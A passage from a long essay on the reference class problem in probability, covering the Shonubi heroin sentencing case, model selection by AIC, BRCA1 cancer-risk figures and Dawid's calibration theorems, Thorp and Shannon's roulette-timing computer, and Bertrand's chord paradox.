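Colyvan, Regan and Ferson (2001), in *Is It a Crime to Belong to a Reference Class?*, objected to the estimate for a different reason, which was that Shonubi belonged to many classes besides that of Nigerian heroin swallowers at JFK. He was also a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, and the average toll collector presumably smuggles no heroin. The class of toll collectors known to smuggle heroin may contain only Shonubi, which would make the estimate 427.4 grams a trip again. He told an agent after his arrest that he owned the heroin, so he also belonged to the class of couriers who carry their own goods, and they may carry different amounts from hired couriers.

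Even choosing between Shonubi's own record and other people's means choosing a reference class, like choosing between Karl's other exams and other students' statistics exams. Weinstein used Shonubi's own record in 1992 when he multiplied his last load by eight, and Boyum used other people's. The two totals (3,419 and 3,452 grams) are close only because Shonubi's last load happened to be near the average.

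Toll collectors are clearly the wrong reference class for sentencing a smuggler. Answering the objection requires a principle that excludes them and also decides harder cases, such as whether to separate owners from hired carriers. Lawyers need such a principle because each side can otherwise pick the class that suits it. In *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, the law professor Edward Cheng (2009) lists DNA evidence, property values and predictions of reoffending among the uses of statistics in court. In *Forks Over Knives*, Greene, Shmueli and colleagues (2020) mention a defendant whose risk of reoffending one tool rated high and another average.

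### Letting a formula choose

Cheng's longer article, *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*, treats the choice of class as model selection, a problem statisticians already know. Each side proposes a model and the court decides which is better by a published criterion, so it does not have to search all possible classes.

The criterion must not simply reward a close fit to past data. A model that puts every house in a class of its own will match every past sale exactly, but it is useless for predicting the price of the next house. The Akaike information criterion (AIC), named after the Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike, therefore charges a model for its complexity:

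AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of quantities the modeller estimates from the data, and L is the likelihood, the probability that the fitted model gives to the observed outcomes. A lower AIC is better. The penalty is needed because a model fits the data used to build it better than it will fit new data. Akaike showed that, in large samples and for reasonably good models, the logarithm of the likelihood is too high as a measure of fit to new data by about one for each estimated quantity.

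Of the clinic's four models, the one without features gives every patient a 0.4 probability of being admitted to hospital. Since 160 patients were admitted and 240 were not, its L is 0.4¹⁶⁰ × 0.6²⁴⁰.

| Model | k | ln L | AIC | Ruth's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No features | 1 | −269.2 | 540.4 | 0.4 |
| Exercise only | 2 | −260.8 | 525.6 | 0.3 |
| Smoking only | 2 | −234.7 | 473.4 | 0.6 |
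| Both | 4 | −224.0 | 456.0 | 0.5 |

The model with both features scores best, even though it has the largest penalty. For Ruth, the calculation measures whether a narrower class has enough cases to be worth using, which Reichenbach's rule left to judgement. Anyone can repeat the calculation, so the result is objective by test in a useful sense. A lawyer who proposed a class only because it helped the client would usually lose to an opponent whose class predicted better.

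But AIC ranks only the models the parties offer. Suppose one side proposes the model without features and the other proposes the exercise model. The exercise model wins, and the court assigns Ruth a probability of 0.3. The rate among patients like her is 0.5, so the losing model's 0.4 was closer. AIC scores a model by its fit to all 400 patients, so the model it favors can be less accurate for the person in court.

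Other criteria can also rank the models differently. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces 2k with k times the logarithm of the number of cases, so with 400 patients each extra quantity adds about 6 to the score instead of 2. Suppose the 100 patients who neither smoke nor exercise come equally from two towns, and 20 from the first town and 10 from the second were admitted. Splitting this group by town lowers the AIC of the best model from 456.0 to 453.2 but raises its BIC from 472.0 to 473.1. For a patient from the first town who neither smokes nor exercises, the probability of admission is therefore 0.4 if the court uses AIC and 0.3 if it uses BIC. Statisticians usually recommend AIC for predicting new cases and BIC for finding the true model among the candidates, so the court would have to decide which of these it was trying to do.

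The larger difficulty in Shonubi's case is the data. AIC estimates how well a model will predict new cases from the same source. The drug agency's reports covered only couriers whom officers had caught, so the best model by AIC would be the best at predicting the loads of couriers who get caught. A penalty for complexity can't correct for the absence of couriers who got through. The two sides would also have to fit their models to the same records, because likelihoods for different sets of outcomes aren't comparable. AIC therefore couldn't compare a model of toll collectors with a model of the 117 swallowers.

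### Does a court need the right class?

The American law professors Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo argued in 2007 that the reference class problem undermines mathematical models of evidence in general. These models typically measure evidence by how much more probable it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. For an eyewitness, that ratio depends on whether we count all eyewitnesses, those who saw a face at a similar distance, or this witness's past identifications. As with Ruth, narrowing the class until it matches exactly leaves only the case itself. Allen and Pardo concluded that these models can't capture the value of evidence, and that jurors do better to compare each side's explanations. Rhee (2007), in *Probability, Policy and the Problem of Reference Class*, likewise calls the apparent objectivity of such numbers "illusory".

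Nance (2007), in *The Reference Class Problem and Mathematical Models of Inference*, concedes that reference class problems are everywhere but denies that they rule out formal analysis. He rejects the claim that researchers who use probability have assumed that each item of evidence has a uniquely correct class, which can be found without judgement. A witness can select a class, and a judge or jury can use the result as a tool.

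Nance's reply succeeds against the general argument. Boyum's calculation would have given a court some information about Shonubi's likely loads even though other classes were available, and Finkelstein's criticism of the 117 reports was available to everyone in the courtroom. But in making this reply, Nance gives up any claim that the number is independent of the person who chose the class. Allen and Pardo prefer to compare explanations, but that needs judgement too, since someone who thinks Shonubi carried about 400 grams on every trip must have some idea of what couriers usually do.

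*The Objective Bayesian Conceptualisation of Proof and Reference Class Problems* (2011), by the mathematician James Franklin, defends a much stronger kind of objectivity. Franklin holds that evidence supports a conclusion to a fixed degree as a matter of strict logic, much as axioms support a theorem, though less conclusively. If all we know is that Tex is a Texan and that 90% of Texans are rich, the probability that Tex is rich is 0.9. As with Hájek's conditional probabilities, learning that Tex is also a philosopher does not refute this number.

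That explains why there are many numbers, but not what we should think about Tex when 90% of Texans and 10% of philosophers are rich. Colyvan and Regan wrote in 2007 that "there is no principled way to establish the relevance of a reference class". Franklin finds this hard to believe, since people and animals judge risks successfully every day. He answers that a feature is relevant if it varies with the outcome, and that the ideal class consists of the cases that share all the relevant features. For Shonubi, that class would be Nigerian drug smugglers at JFK in that period, provided there was no evidence that any other recorded feature mattered. Toll collecting is irrelevant because we have no reason to think it affects how much a smuggler swallows.

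This is a good reason for ignoring toll collectors, but it depends on what someone has recorded. If the agency never noted whether couriers owned their heroin, nobody can check whether ownership is relevant. Testing features one at a time can also mislead. Suppose the admission rate were 0.6 for patients who both smoke and exercise and for patients who do neither, and 0.2 for patients who do only one. If the four groups were of equal size, neither feature alone would be correlated with admission, but the two together would separate high-risk patients from low-risk ones. Testing all combinations avoids this problem, but the number of combinations doubles with each new feature. Franklin also acknowledges that when too few cases share all the relevant features, as may happen with Texan philosophers, one must somehow trade off the broader classes against each other, and he says that work on this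 continues.

### Alfred at the rodeo

The choice of reference class is separate from the decision to act on it, as a puzzle about a rodeo shows. In the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's original version, 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 have paid. There are no tickets or witnesses. Each spectator has a 0.501 probability of being a gatecrasher, and a civil court normally requires only that a claim be more probable than not. The organiser could then win against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid.

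The philosopher Renée Bolinger published a variant in 2020 that adds a conflict between reference classes. Only 10 of the 1,000 spectators paid. Ten spectators are Boy Scouts, 9 of whom paid, and three are Canadians, 2 of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout there. The probability that he paid is 0.01 based on all spectators, 0.9 based on the Scouts and about 0.67 based on the Canadians.

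In fact, we can deduce from these figures that Alfred paid. Nine Scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so one of them must be both a Scout and a Canadian, and Alfred is the only person who is both. A forecaster who used only one of the three rates would have missed this.

If eleven people paid instead, the figures no longer settle whether Alfred did. He may have paid, or the payers may be the nine other Scouts and the two other Canadians. A model based on being a Scout now has an AIC of about 39, and one based on being Canadian has about 110, so Cheng's method would choose the Scouts and give Alfred a 0.9 probability of having paid. Being a Scout accounts for nine of the eleven payments, which is a reasonable basis for a bet. But the records contain no other Canadian Scout, so no criterion can use them to determine how being Canadian changes the rate among Scouts.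 Only evidence about Alfred himself would help, such as testimony from a friend who saw him at the gate.

A selection rule also cannot decide what a court should do with the number. In Cohen's version there is one class and one rate, and courts would still normally refuse to find against a spectator. A court that found against everyone would make 499 mistakes, and one that found against no one would make 501. Under the probability rule, finding against everyone is better, but only if taking money from a person who paid is no worse than letting a gatecrasher off. Franklin accepts the inference about each spectator as good logic but suggests that the law may require more because it is unfair to decide against a person on statistics alone.

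## Angelina Jolie's 87 per cent

The appeal judges could decline to act on a group rate in the case of Shonubi's heroin, but a patient with a bad genetic test result can't, because doing nothing is also a decision about her health. On 14 May 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote in the *New York Times* that surgeons had removed both her breasts, although she did not have cancer. She carried a harmful mutation in BRCA1, a gene that normally helps cells to repair their DNA, and her doctors "estimated that I had an 87 percent risk of breast cancer". She added that the risk differs from woman to woman. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Angelina Jolie describes dealing with the cancer time bomb* (2013), she was 37, and her mother had died of ovarian cancer at 56. DW's *Jolie has double mastectomy* (2013) quotes her as writing that the surgery had cut her own risk to under 5%.

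Dawid traces the 87% to the website of Myriad Genetics, a company that sold BRCA tests. The website put the risk of developing breast cancer by the age of 70 at "up to 87%" for people with a mutation in the BRCA1 or BRCA2 gene. The newspaper left out both "up to" and the age, and presented the figure as Jolie's own risk. Dawid asks whether Jolie or her doctor was right to read it that way.

### Which carriers?

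The website's figure matches a 1994 estimate, which had a 95% interval of 72% to 95% and was based on families with several cases of breast or ovarian cancer. Geneticists had collected these families to help them find the gene, and families with more cases were more useful for this.

Families with several cases of breast cancer are likely to have other risk factors besides the mutation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a carrier's risk is 0.8 in half of the families with the mutation and 0.4 in the other half, because of other genes. The average risk is then 0.6. Researchers recruit only families in which three carriers have all had breast cancer. That happens in 51% of the high-risk families and 6% of the others, so about 89% of the recruited families are high-risk. A fourth carrier in a recruited family has a risk of 0.76. The researchers can leave the first three cases out of their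 count and still get 0.76, because that is the correct rate for the recruited families.

Later researchers found carriers in other ways and got other rates.

| BRCA1 carriers counted | By age | Developed breast cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Members of families with several cases | 70 | 87% |
| Relatives of patients whom researchers chose without regard to family history | 70 | 65% |
| The same, if the patient had breast cancer before 35 | 70 | 87% |
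| The same, if the patient had breast cancer at 35 or later | 70 | 61% |
| The same, if the patient had ovarian cancer | 70 | 54% |
| Women whom researchers followed forward, mostly from family clinics | 70 | 66% |
| The same women | 80 | 72% |
| UK Biobank volunteers with an affected parent, brother or sister | 60 | 45% |
| UK Biobank volunteers without one | 60 | 23% |

The figures in the second to fifth rows come from 22 studies that together tested more than 8,000 patients with breast or ovarian cancer. When a patient had a mutation, the researchers counted the cancers among her relatives. The only affected relative in the newspaper reports is Jolie's mother, who had ovarian cancer, which would put Jolie in the 54% group. Her doctors presumably knew much more about her family than newspaper readers did, and may have had good reason to choose a higher figure. But a reader with only the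 public facts could defend 87%, 65% or 54%.

Risk estimates based on cancers among relatives depend on what families remember and on how analysts correct for the way they found each family. Kuchenbaecker, Hopper and colleagues (2017), in *Risks of Breast, Ovarian, and Contralateral Breast Cancer*, avoided both problems by recruiting carriers who did not yet have cancer and following them. Among 3,886 women with a BRCA1 or BRCA2 mutation, 426 developed breast cancer during the study. For BRCA1 carriers, the risk by age 80 was 72% (interval 65% to 79%). Jolie's figure is comparable with the risk by age 70, which *BRCA Mutations and Breast Cancer Prevention* gives as 66%.

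Kuchenbaecker and colleagues also found large differences among carriers. BRCA1 carriers with two or more affected relatives developed breast cancer at about twice the rate of those with none. The rate was 46% higher for women whose mutation lay outside a central stretch of the gene. But 94% of the women in the whole cohort had come through family clinics, so even this large study provides little evidence about carriers with no family history.

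### A dispute over carriers without a family history

Jackson, Weedon and colleagues (2023), in *Influence of family history on penetrance of hereditary cancers*, looked for such carriers in UK Biobank, a research database of British volunteers who joined between the ages of 40 and 69. They found 230 women with a harmful BRCA1 variant among 454,712 participants. By age 60 the estimated risk was 44.7% for the 78 women with an affected parent, brother or sister and 22.8% for the other 152.

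Manchanda, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *Penetrance estimates of hereditary cancers in a population setting*, objected that these figures were too low, because women who had died of breast cancer before recruitment could not volunteer and people who volunteer for research tend to be healthier than average. Manchanda and colleagues also objected to comparing the risk up to age 60 with the British threshold for referral to a specialist clinic, which is a lifetime risk of 30%. From the same data they calculated a risk of about 60% by age 80 for a carrier without a family history.

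Jackson, Weedon and colleagues (2024) accepted in their reply, *Response to Penetrance estimates of hereditary cancers in a population setting*, that their estimates were a lower bound. They also counted the BRCA1 carriers who were already over 60 and found that 33.9% had developed breast cancer by that age. The yearly rates from the 22 pooled studies imply about 54% by 60, so a gap of about 20 points remains even when the ages match. Some of the gap is probably due to the missing women, and some to a real difference between women who volunteer for a database and women with a relative who had cancer.

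Jackson and colleagues consider a healthy mother whose doctors sequence her genome to explain her child's developmental delay and happen to find a BRCA1 mutation. They ask which cohort best represents her. This is the problem Venn raised, but they have better data. Women in family clinics have more affected relatives than she has, and UK Biobank's volunteers are healthier than the public.

Both sides agree that a risk assessment should include family history. Manchanda and colleagues recommend established tools such as CanRisk, which combines many facts about a woman in one calculation. CanRisk runs on a model called BOADICEA. An early version, described in *A comprehensive model for familial breast cancer*, allowed for many genes of small effect besides BRCA1 and BRCA2. That version estimated a BRCA1 carrier's risk at only 36.5% by age 70. The combined effect of the other genes was large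 enough that a woman one standard deviation above the middle would have about 3.6 times the middle rate.

The present model has many more inputs. *Evaluating the performance of the Breast and Ovarian Analysis of Disease Incidence* reports a test on 217,885 women in UK Biobank, of whom 6,838 developed breast cancer within ten years. The data covered eight genes, a score that sums many common genetic variants, and facts such as the age at which a woman's periods began. A counsellor can use such a tool to give a carrier a more specific figure than any in the table above. But there is little evidence on rare combinations of these inputs, since only 107 of the women had a BRCA1 mutation and only 14 of those developed breast cancer within ten years.

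### From the group to the person

Dawid distinguishes two ways to arrive at an individual's risk. The usual way is to take the frequency in a group and apply it to a member, as Jolie's doctors did. Von Mises refused to do this for any single person, and anyone who does it needs a reason to think that the person is like the rest of the group.

A strict frequentist would have to believe that the members are identical in every relevant respect, which nobody believes of women with BRCA1 mutations. Someone who treats probability as a degree of belief needs only the weaker assumption that the cases are exchangeable. You regard cases as exchangeable if you would give any pattern of outcomes the same probability after the names were shuffled. De Finetti proved that if you judge an endless series exchangeable, you must expect the frequency of the outcome to settle at some limit. If you then learned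 that limit and nothing else, you would have to adopt it as your probability for each member.

A doctor who knows only that two women carry the mutation can reasonably treat them as exchangeable and give both 65%. If he then learns that one woman's sister had breast cancer at 30, he can no longer treat them as exchangeable, and 65% is no longer his probability for either. A doctor always knows something that distinguishes his patient, so he still faces the reference class problem. Dawid uses the term "individualized" risk for the frequency in whatever group the doctor chooses. He thinks it can be extremely helpful, but denies that it establishes the woman's individual risk.

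He also points out that several figures can deserve a patient's trust at once. If Jolie had known nothing and then learned only the 87%, she should have adopted it, and the same is true of the 65%. It is much harder to say what she should think after hearing several figures. Suppose two doctors both start at 50% and each reaches 70% from separate, independent evidence. A patient who combined their evidence would arrive at about 84%. If both doctors had relied on the same evidence, she should stay at 70%.

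### From the person to the group

Dawid's second route instead starts with a forecast for each person, whatever its origin, and works out what the forecasts imply about groups. Suppose that eight carriers come to a clinic one after another, and four forecasters each give every woman a probability of breast cancer by age 70. The numbers are invented, and eight women are far too few for a real test, but a small group makes the arithmetic easy.

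| Woman | Mother had breast cancer | Developed it herself | Amy | Ben | Cara | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | no | no | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | yes | yes | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 4 | no | no | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 5 | no | yes | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 6 | yes | no | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 7 | no | no | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
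| 8 | yes | yes | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The weakest test is overall calibration. Write p for a forecast and e for an outcome, which is 1 if the woman develops cancer and 0 if she does not. Over a long series of N women, the difference

(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N)/N − (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N)/N

should shrink towards zero. Each forecaster's column adds up to 4, and four women developed cancer, so all four forecasters pass.

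Calibration by predicted value checks whether, among women given the same forecast, the share who developed cancer matches that forecast. Amy gave 0.75 to four women, one of whom developed cancer, and 0.25 to four others, three of whom did. Her forecasts are the reverse of the actual rates, so she fails. Ben gave everyone 0.5, and half of them developed cancer, so he passes even though his forecasts don't distinguish between the women.

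To test subset calibration, the tester picks a group, such as every second woman, without looking at the women's records or outcomes. Ben expects two cancers among the odd-numbered women, but there were three. Perhaps the clinic books urgent referrals into alternate appointments. Cara noticed the alternation, so she expects three cancers among the odd-numbered women and one among the even-numbered, which is what happened.

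The tester can also use the records that the forecasters had. Four of the women had mothers with breast cancer, and three of those four women developed it. Cara expects only two cancers in this group, because she ignored the mothers. Dan expects three, and he also gets the odd-numbered women right.

In the strongest version, the forecasts must be calibrated on every group that a computer program could select from the information base. Dawid (2004), in *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World*, calls this computable calibration. The program decides whether to include each case in the series, using anything known before that case's outcome, including earlier outcomes. If it selects infinitely many cases, the difference between their average forecast and the observed frequency must shrink to zero. Without the restriction to programs, some rule would happen to select exactly the women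 who went on to develop cancer, and any forecaster who could not foresee the outcomes would fail.

It is fair to hold a forecaster to such tests even if she never agreed to them. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid proved that a forecaster whose probabilities are consistent with one another must be certain that she will pass. If she fails, an event to which she gave zero probability has happened, and that discredits her whole set of forecasts.

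### Why two successful forecasters must agree

*Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (Dawid, 1985) proves that any two forecasters' predictions must converge if both compute them from the same information base and pass all of these calibration tests.

To sketch the proof, suppose that Dan's forecast exceeded Cara's by more than 0.1 for infinitely many women. A program could compute both forecasts and select exactly those women. Dan's average forecast for them would be more than 0.1 above Cara's, but their frequency of cancer can't match both averages, so at least one forecaster would fail. If both pass, gaps of more than 0.1 must therefore eventually stop, and the same argument works for any other gap, however small.

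The eight women are a small example of this. Dan's forecast is higher than Cara's for women 1, 3, 6 and 8. He expects three cancers among these four, she expects two, and three occurred. These are the women whose mothers had breast cancer, so comparing the two forecasts reveals the fact that Cara overlooked.

The theorem is the best reason so far to think that a forecast can be objective without being a chance. Kyburg and Salmon needed a rule for choosing the right reference class, but here the forecaster doesn't choose, because she has to be right about all the classes in the information base at once. Dawid wrote that we can regard the agreed values as "correct objective probability forecasts" for the actual series of outcomes.

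### What the theorem leaves open

The agreed values depend on the information base. If the clinic had not recorded the mothers' illnesses, nobody could have used them to fault Cara's forecasts, and Dan could not have made his. Dawid regards this dependence as a merit, because it explains how someone who thinks every cancer has determining causes can still sensibly forecast 65%. Forecasters who knew all those causes would eventually have to forecast 0% or 100%, but doctors don't know them all.

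*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* uses an example to show how far the agreed value may be from any hidden truth. Suppose that before time began, God picked the rainy days at random, so that each day's true probability of rain is 0 or 1. Forecasters who see only the date and past weather can't discover the list. The only forecasts that pass every computable test are those that settle at 0.5 in the long run, although no day's true probability is 0.5.

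The theorem also gives no information about any particular woman's risk. A forecaster could replace her first thousand forecasts with random numbers and still pass every test, because a finite number of errors has no effect on an average over infinitely many forecasts. Changing Jolie's figure from 87% to 54% or 2% would therefore not affect whether the system that produced it is valid.

There is also no general way to find the agreed values. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that no forecasting method of this kind can guarantee its own calibration. A method fails, for example, if the event happens exactly when its forecast is below 0.5, because the event then always follows a low forecast and never a high one. Dawid adds that for some series no computable forecasts pass all the tests, so there are no values to agree on.

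Dawid's second route has a further limit, which matters most for the mother whose mutation doctors found by accident. He notes that the route depends on the population of cases and, in practice, on how someone arranges them in a single series. Suppose one forecaster's series consists of women from family clinics and another's of volunteers. Both could record the same facts about each woman and pass every test on their own series, yet give this mother quite different risks. We could merge the two series and record how each woman came to be included, but this adds a fact to the information base, and the merged series still contains few women like her.

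Chang, Diana and Tolbert (2024), in *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference*, take Dawid's result to show that forecasters who pass such tests solve the reference class problem. The problem matters in practice. In a comparison they describe, three scores for the risk of heart disease led to conflicting advice about aspirin for at least 60% of the patients who might have received it. But their conclusion is too strong. Dawid's theorem removes the choice among groups only within one information base and one population, and only in the limit. The three heart scores came from different data, a difference the theorem doesn't cover. Computer scientists have developed a finite version of Dawid's test, multicalibration, for a large but limited collection of groups.

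The theorem therefore supports a weaker form of objectivity given the information than the Uniqueness Thesis does. Two doctors who read the same records may give different figures without either being irrational. The theorem shows only that if they went on forecasting forever and their figures did not converge, the outcomes would discredit at least one set of forecasts. Any agreement would come more from testing against outcomes than from the evidence the doctors shared at the start.

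### What a patient can take from a figure

A figure such as 87% depends on which women it describes and up to what age. On the pooled yearly rates, and ignoring deaths from other causes, 65% of carriers develop breast cancer by 70. The risk by 70 is about 62% for a carrier who has reached 37 without cancer, as Jolie had, and about 25% for one who has reached 60 without it. The figure also depends on what counts as breast cancer. Kuchenbaecker and colleagues' estimate of 72% by age 80 falls to 68% if it excludes the known cases of very early disease that had not spread into the surrounding tissue.

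The interval from 65% to 79% shows how precisely the researchers know the rate for the whole group. An individual woman's risk need not lie within it, and carriers with and without affected relatives may well fall above or below it. Dawid criticises an attempt to calculate such a margin for one person. Its proponents considered a card game in which the player wins unless the card is a diamond, and gave the 75% chance of winning a single deal a margin of 12% to 99%. But the player either wins or loses a single deal, and such a margin does not usefully describe this.

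Dawid does not want to abandon individual risk, but he thinks anyone who uses the term should explain what they mean by it. A doctor could tell a patient roughly how many in a hundred carriers with a family history like hers develop breast cancer by 70, and also give her the figure from a tool that uses more facts.

How much the choice of figure matters depends on what a carrier would do with it. If surgery cuts every carrier's risk by the proportion Jolie reported, it would lower an 87% risk to about 5% and a 54% risk to about 3%. Some women would have the operation at either figure and some at neither. For a woman who would have it at 87% but not at 54%, the choice of reference class determines whether she has surgery.

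## The roulette wheel

The risk estimate for a carrier of a BRCA1 mutation depends on which women her doctor counts, but a gambler at a roulette table doesn't seem to face any such choice. A European wheel has 37 numbered pockets, and the ball drops into one of them, so each number has a probability of 1/37. That probability is the same on a Tuesday or after five reds in a row. In Salmon's terms, the class of spins looks homogeneous, because the usual ways of dividing it leave the frequency of each number the same.

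The figure also looks like a fact about the wheel because records can show that a wheel departs from it. Small and Tse (2012), in *Predicting the outcome of roulette*, retell the story of an English mechanic called Jagger, who is said to have taken six assistants to Monte Carlo in 1873. They logged the numbers at six tables for five weeks and found that each wheel had its own bias. Jagger won steadily until the casino moved the partitions between the pockets. Casinos now take care to keep their wheels balanced, since their income depends on it. They pay 35 to 1 on a single number, so on a fair wheel a bettor loses an average of 1/37 of each stake, or 2.7%.

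### Timing the ball

*The Invention of the First Wearable Computer* (Thorp, 1998) describes how Thorp, as a physics student in 1955, came to think that a well-made roulette wheel might be predictable precisely because it was well made. Its ball would move as smoothly as a planet, and most casinos took bets until the ball had only a revolution or two left. From 1960 he worked on the idea with Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. They put a regulation wheel from Reno on a billiard table in Shannon's basement and timed it with a clock readable to a hundredth of a second.

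The ball slows as it circles the track, and on a level wheel it always leaves the track at about the same speed. Someone who times one revolution can therefore work out how many revolutions remain and where the ball will fall. The inner wheel, which carries the numbers and turns the other way, slows so gradually that its position when the ball falls is easy to predict. The ball's motion after that is much less regular, because metal deflectors knock about half the balls off course and the ridges between the pockets scatter them further.

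The finished computer had twelve transistors and was the size of a cigarette pack. The person timing the wheel pressed switches with his big toes, and a tiny loudspeaker in the bettor's ear played eight repeating tones, one for each eighth of the wheel. When the ball completed the timed revolution, the tones stopped, and the last one indicated the eighth to bet on.

With practice, Thorp and Shannon cut their timing errors from about 0.03 to 0.01 seconds. Their predictions of the final resting place then had a standard deviation of about 10 pockets, and any standard deviation below about 16 would have been profitable. They calculated an expected gain of 44% on the best single number and 43% on the best eighth of the wheel. Since a winning bet on a single number returns 36 times the stake, a 44% gain means that the best number had a probability of 0.04. An American wheel has 38 pockets, so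 without a prediction each number has a probability of 1/38, or about 0.026. If the errors follow the bell curve that Thorp assumed, the number on the opposite side of the wheel had a probability of about 0.013.

These figures come from the basement. The predictions seemed equally good in Las Vegas in 1961, but the hair-thin wires to the earpiece kept breaking, so Thorp and Shannon never bet more than ten-cent chips. Nevada banned such devices in 1985.

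Small and Tse later published a test of the same idea on a casino-grade wheel. Timing the ball by hand, they predicted the correct half of the wheel in 13 of 22 spins, which would have returned 18% on the bets. That is weak evidence, since someone guessing at random would get 13 or more right over a fifth of the time. They also predicted the exact pocket three times, which would happen by chance in only about one such trial in fifty.

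They then mounted a camera above the wheel and predicted 700 spins. The ball landed in the predicted pocket more often than chance would explain, and in a pocket about a quarter of the wheel before it less often than chance would explain. For 30 of the 37 positions, though, the count was within the ordinary range for chance. Small and Tse conclude that prediction is possible but the margin for profit is slim. A tilted table would make the margin much larger, because the ball then tends to leave the track on one side. They add that Thorp found a usable tilt in about a third of the Las Vegas wheels he studied.

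### Equal ignorance, equal probability

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace would have said that the timings changed only what the bettor knew. He imagined an intellect that knew every position and force in the universe and could therefore foresee everything, including where the ball would stop. People need probabilities because they know less. On his classical account, the probability of an event is the proportion of equally possible cases in which it happens, and cases are equally possible when we are equally undecided about them.

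Two ordinary gamblers should agree that a given number has a probability of 1/37. A gambler with Thorp's computer should give it a different probability because the computer provides extra information, not because probability is a matter of taste. Laplace's probabilities are therefore objective given the information, and that kind of objectivity looks most secure in roulette.

The rule behind the 1/37 is the principle of indifference, which the economist John Maynard Keynes named and criticised. If we know of no reason to favour one of several alternatives, we should give them all the same probability. But we can often describe the alternatives in several ways, and the probability can depend on which description we use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has the example of a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot, about which we know nothing else. Indifference over length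 gives a probability of 1/2 that a cube's side is at most half a foot. Such a cube has faces of at most a quarter of a square foot and a volume of at most an eighth of a cubic foot, so indifference over area gives the same event a probability of 1/4, and indifference over volume gives it 1/8.

The same puzzle arises at the roulette table. Suppose Shannon knows only that the ball's next revolution will take between half a second and one second. If he treats all times in that range as equally probable, the probability that it takes less than 0.75 seconds is 1/2. But he could equally well say that the ball will make between one and two revolutions per second. A revolution takes less than 0.75 seconds if the speed is above 1.33 revolutions per second, and if he treats all speeds as equally probable, the probability of that is 2/3.

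Physics provides a more serious case. Suppose two particles can each be in one of two states, and we want the probability that both are in the same state. If we can tell the particles apart, there are four arrangements, and the particles share a state in two of them, so the probability is 1/2. If we count only how many particles are in each state, there are three arrangements, and the probability is 2/3. The second way of counting works for photons. Electrons cannot share a state, so for them the probability is 0. According to the encyclopedia, no known particles follow the first way of counting. Physicists had to learn from experience which arrangements to treat as equally likely.

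### Jaynes and the straws

The American physicist Edwin Jaynes thought people had applied the principle at the wrong level. In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), he proposes that we be indifferent between problems instead of between events. Two people with the same knowledge must assign the same probabilities. So if a problem has an answer, that answer can't depend on anything the statement of the problem leaves out.

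His test case was a paradox that the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published in 1889. Someone draws a chord (a straight line joining two points on a circle) at random. What is the probability that it is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle? There are at least three ways to treat the possible chords as equally likely, and the last column of the table gives a physical procedure for each.

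| Spread evenly | Which chords are longer | Probability | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the centre to the chord | Those within half a radius | 1/2 | Throw long straws at the circle |
| Direction of the chord from a point on the edge | The middle third of directions | 1/3 | Let a stick fall from a point on the edge |
| Midpoint of the chord over the circle's area | Midpoints in an inner circle with a quarter of the area | 1/4 | Throw a dart and centre a straw on it |

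Bertrand's question does not specify the size or position of the circle, so Jaynes argued that the answer must stay the same if the circle is slightly larger, smaller or further to the left. He imagined straws falling on the floor and forming chords where they crossed a circle. If the midpoints of the chords were evenly spread over one circle, they could not also be evenly spread over an overlapping one, which rules out 1/4. The same kind of argument rules out 1/3 and leaves 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague then threw broom straws at a five-inch circle, and the lengths of the 128 resulting chords fitted his prediction closely.

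He also explained why a calculation about knowledge should match what happens when straws are thrown onto a floor. If the throws gave a different result, that result would have to vary from one circle to another, and a person who can barely hit the circle lacks the skill to make it vary.

The argument works well for roulette. An ordinary gambler doesn't know which number was under the ball at launch, so rotating the ring of numbers by any number of pockets doesn't change their problem. The only probabilities that stay the same under every rotation are 1/37 for each number. For a gambler who has timed the ball and the inner wheel, rotating the numbers does change the problem, so 1/37 no longer follows.

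For Bertrand's chord, however, the argument depends on making the chords by throwing straws. *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (Drory, 2015) shows that the same requirements about size, position and direction can yield any of the three answers, depending on how the chords are made. If thrown darts mark the midpoints, each dart stays where it is when the circle moves, so the requirement about position demands evenly spread midpoints. Drory also stood a pointed stick on the edge of a circle and let it fall 700 times. It fell across the circle 363 times, and 123 of those chords were longer than the triangle's side, a proportion of 0.339, which is close to 1/3.

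Drory concludes that "at random" is an incomplete description which symmetry cannot complete, so we have to choose the procedure before we can learn anything from the symmetries. Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the principle of indifference*, identifies two strategies for resolving the paradox. One separates different questions that the wording conflates, and the other tries to show that the question has a single answer. Drory's results favour the first. Jaynes acknowledged that he couldn't see how to apply his method to a similar puzzle about a mixture of water and wine. He suspected that its statement leaves so much unspecified that no answer could satisfy all the requirements.

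### Why the croupier's habits hardly matter

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré explained why a roulette bettor can mostly ignore the puzzle about speeds and times. He considered a simpler wheel with no ball, painted in narrow red and black sectors, where the bet is on the colour that stops at a pointer. How far the wheel turns depends on how hard the croupier pushes it. His argument works for almost any pattern of pushes, so mathematicians call it the method of arbitrary functions.

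On a graph with the distance the wheel turns along the bottom, a smooth curve is high over the distances the croupier often produces and low over the rare ones. The area under the curve can be divided into thin vertical stripes, alternately red and black, to show which colour stops at the pointer. The curve hardly changes height from one stripe to the next, so each red stripe has almost the same area as the black stripe beside it, and the total red area is almost equal to the total black area.

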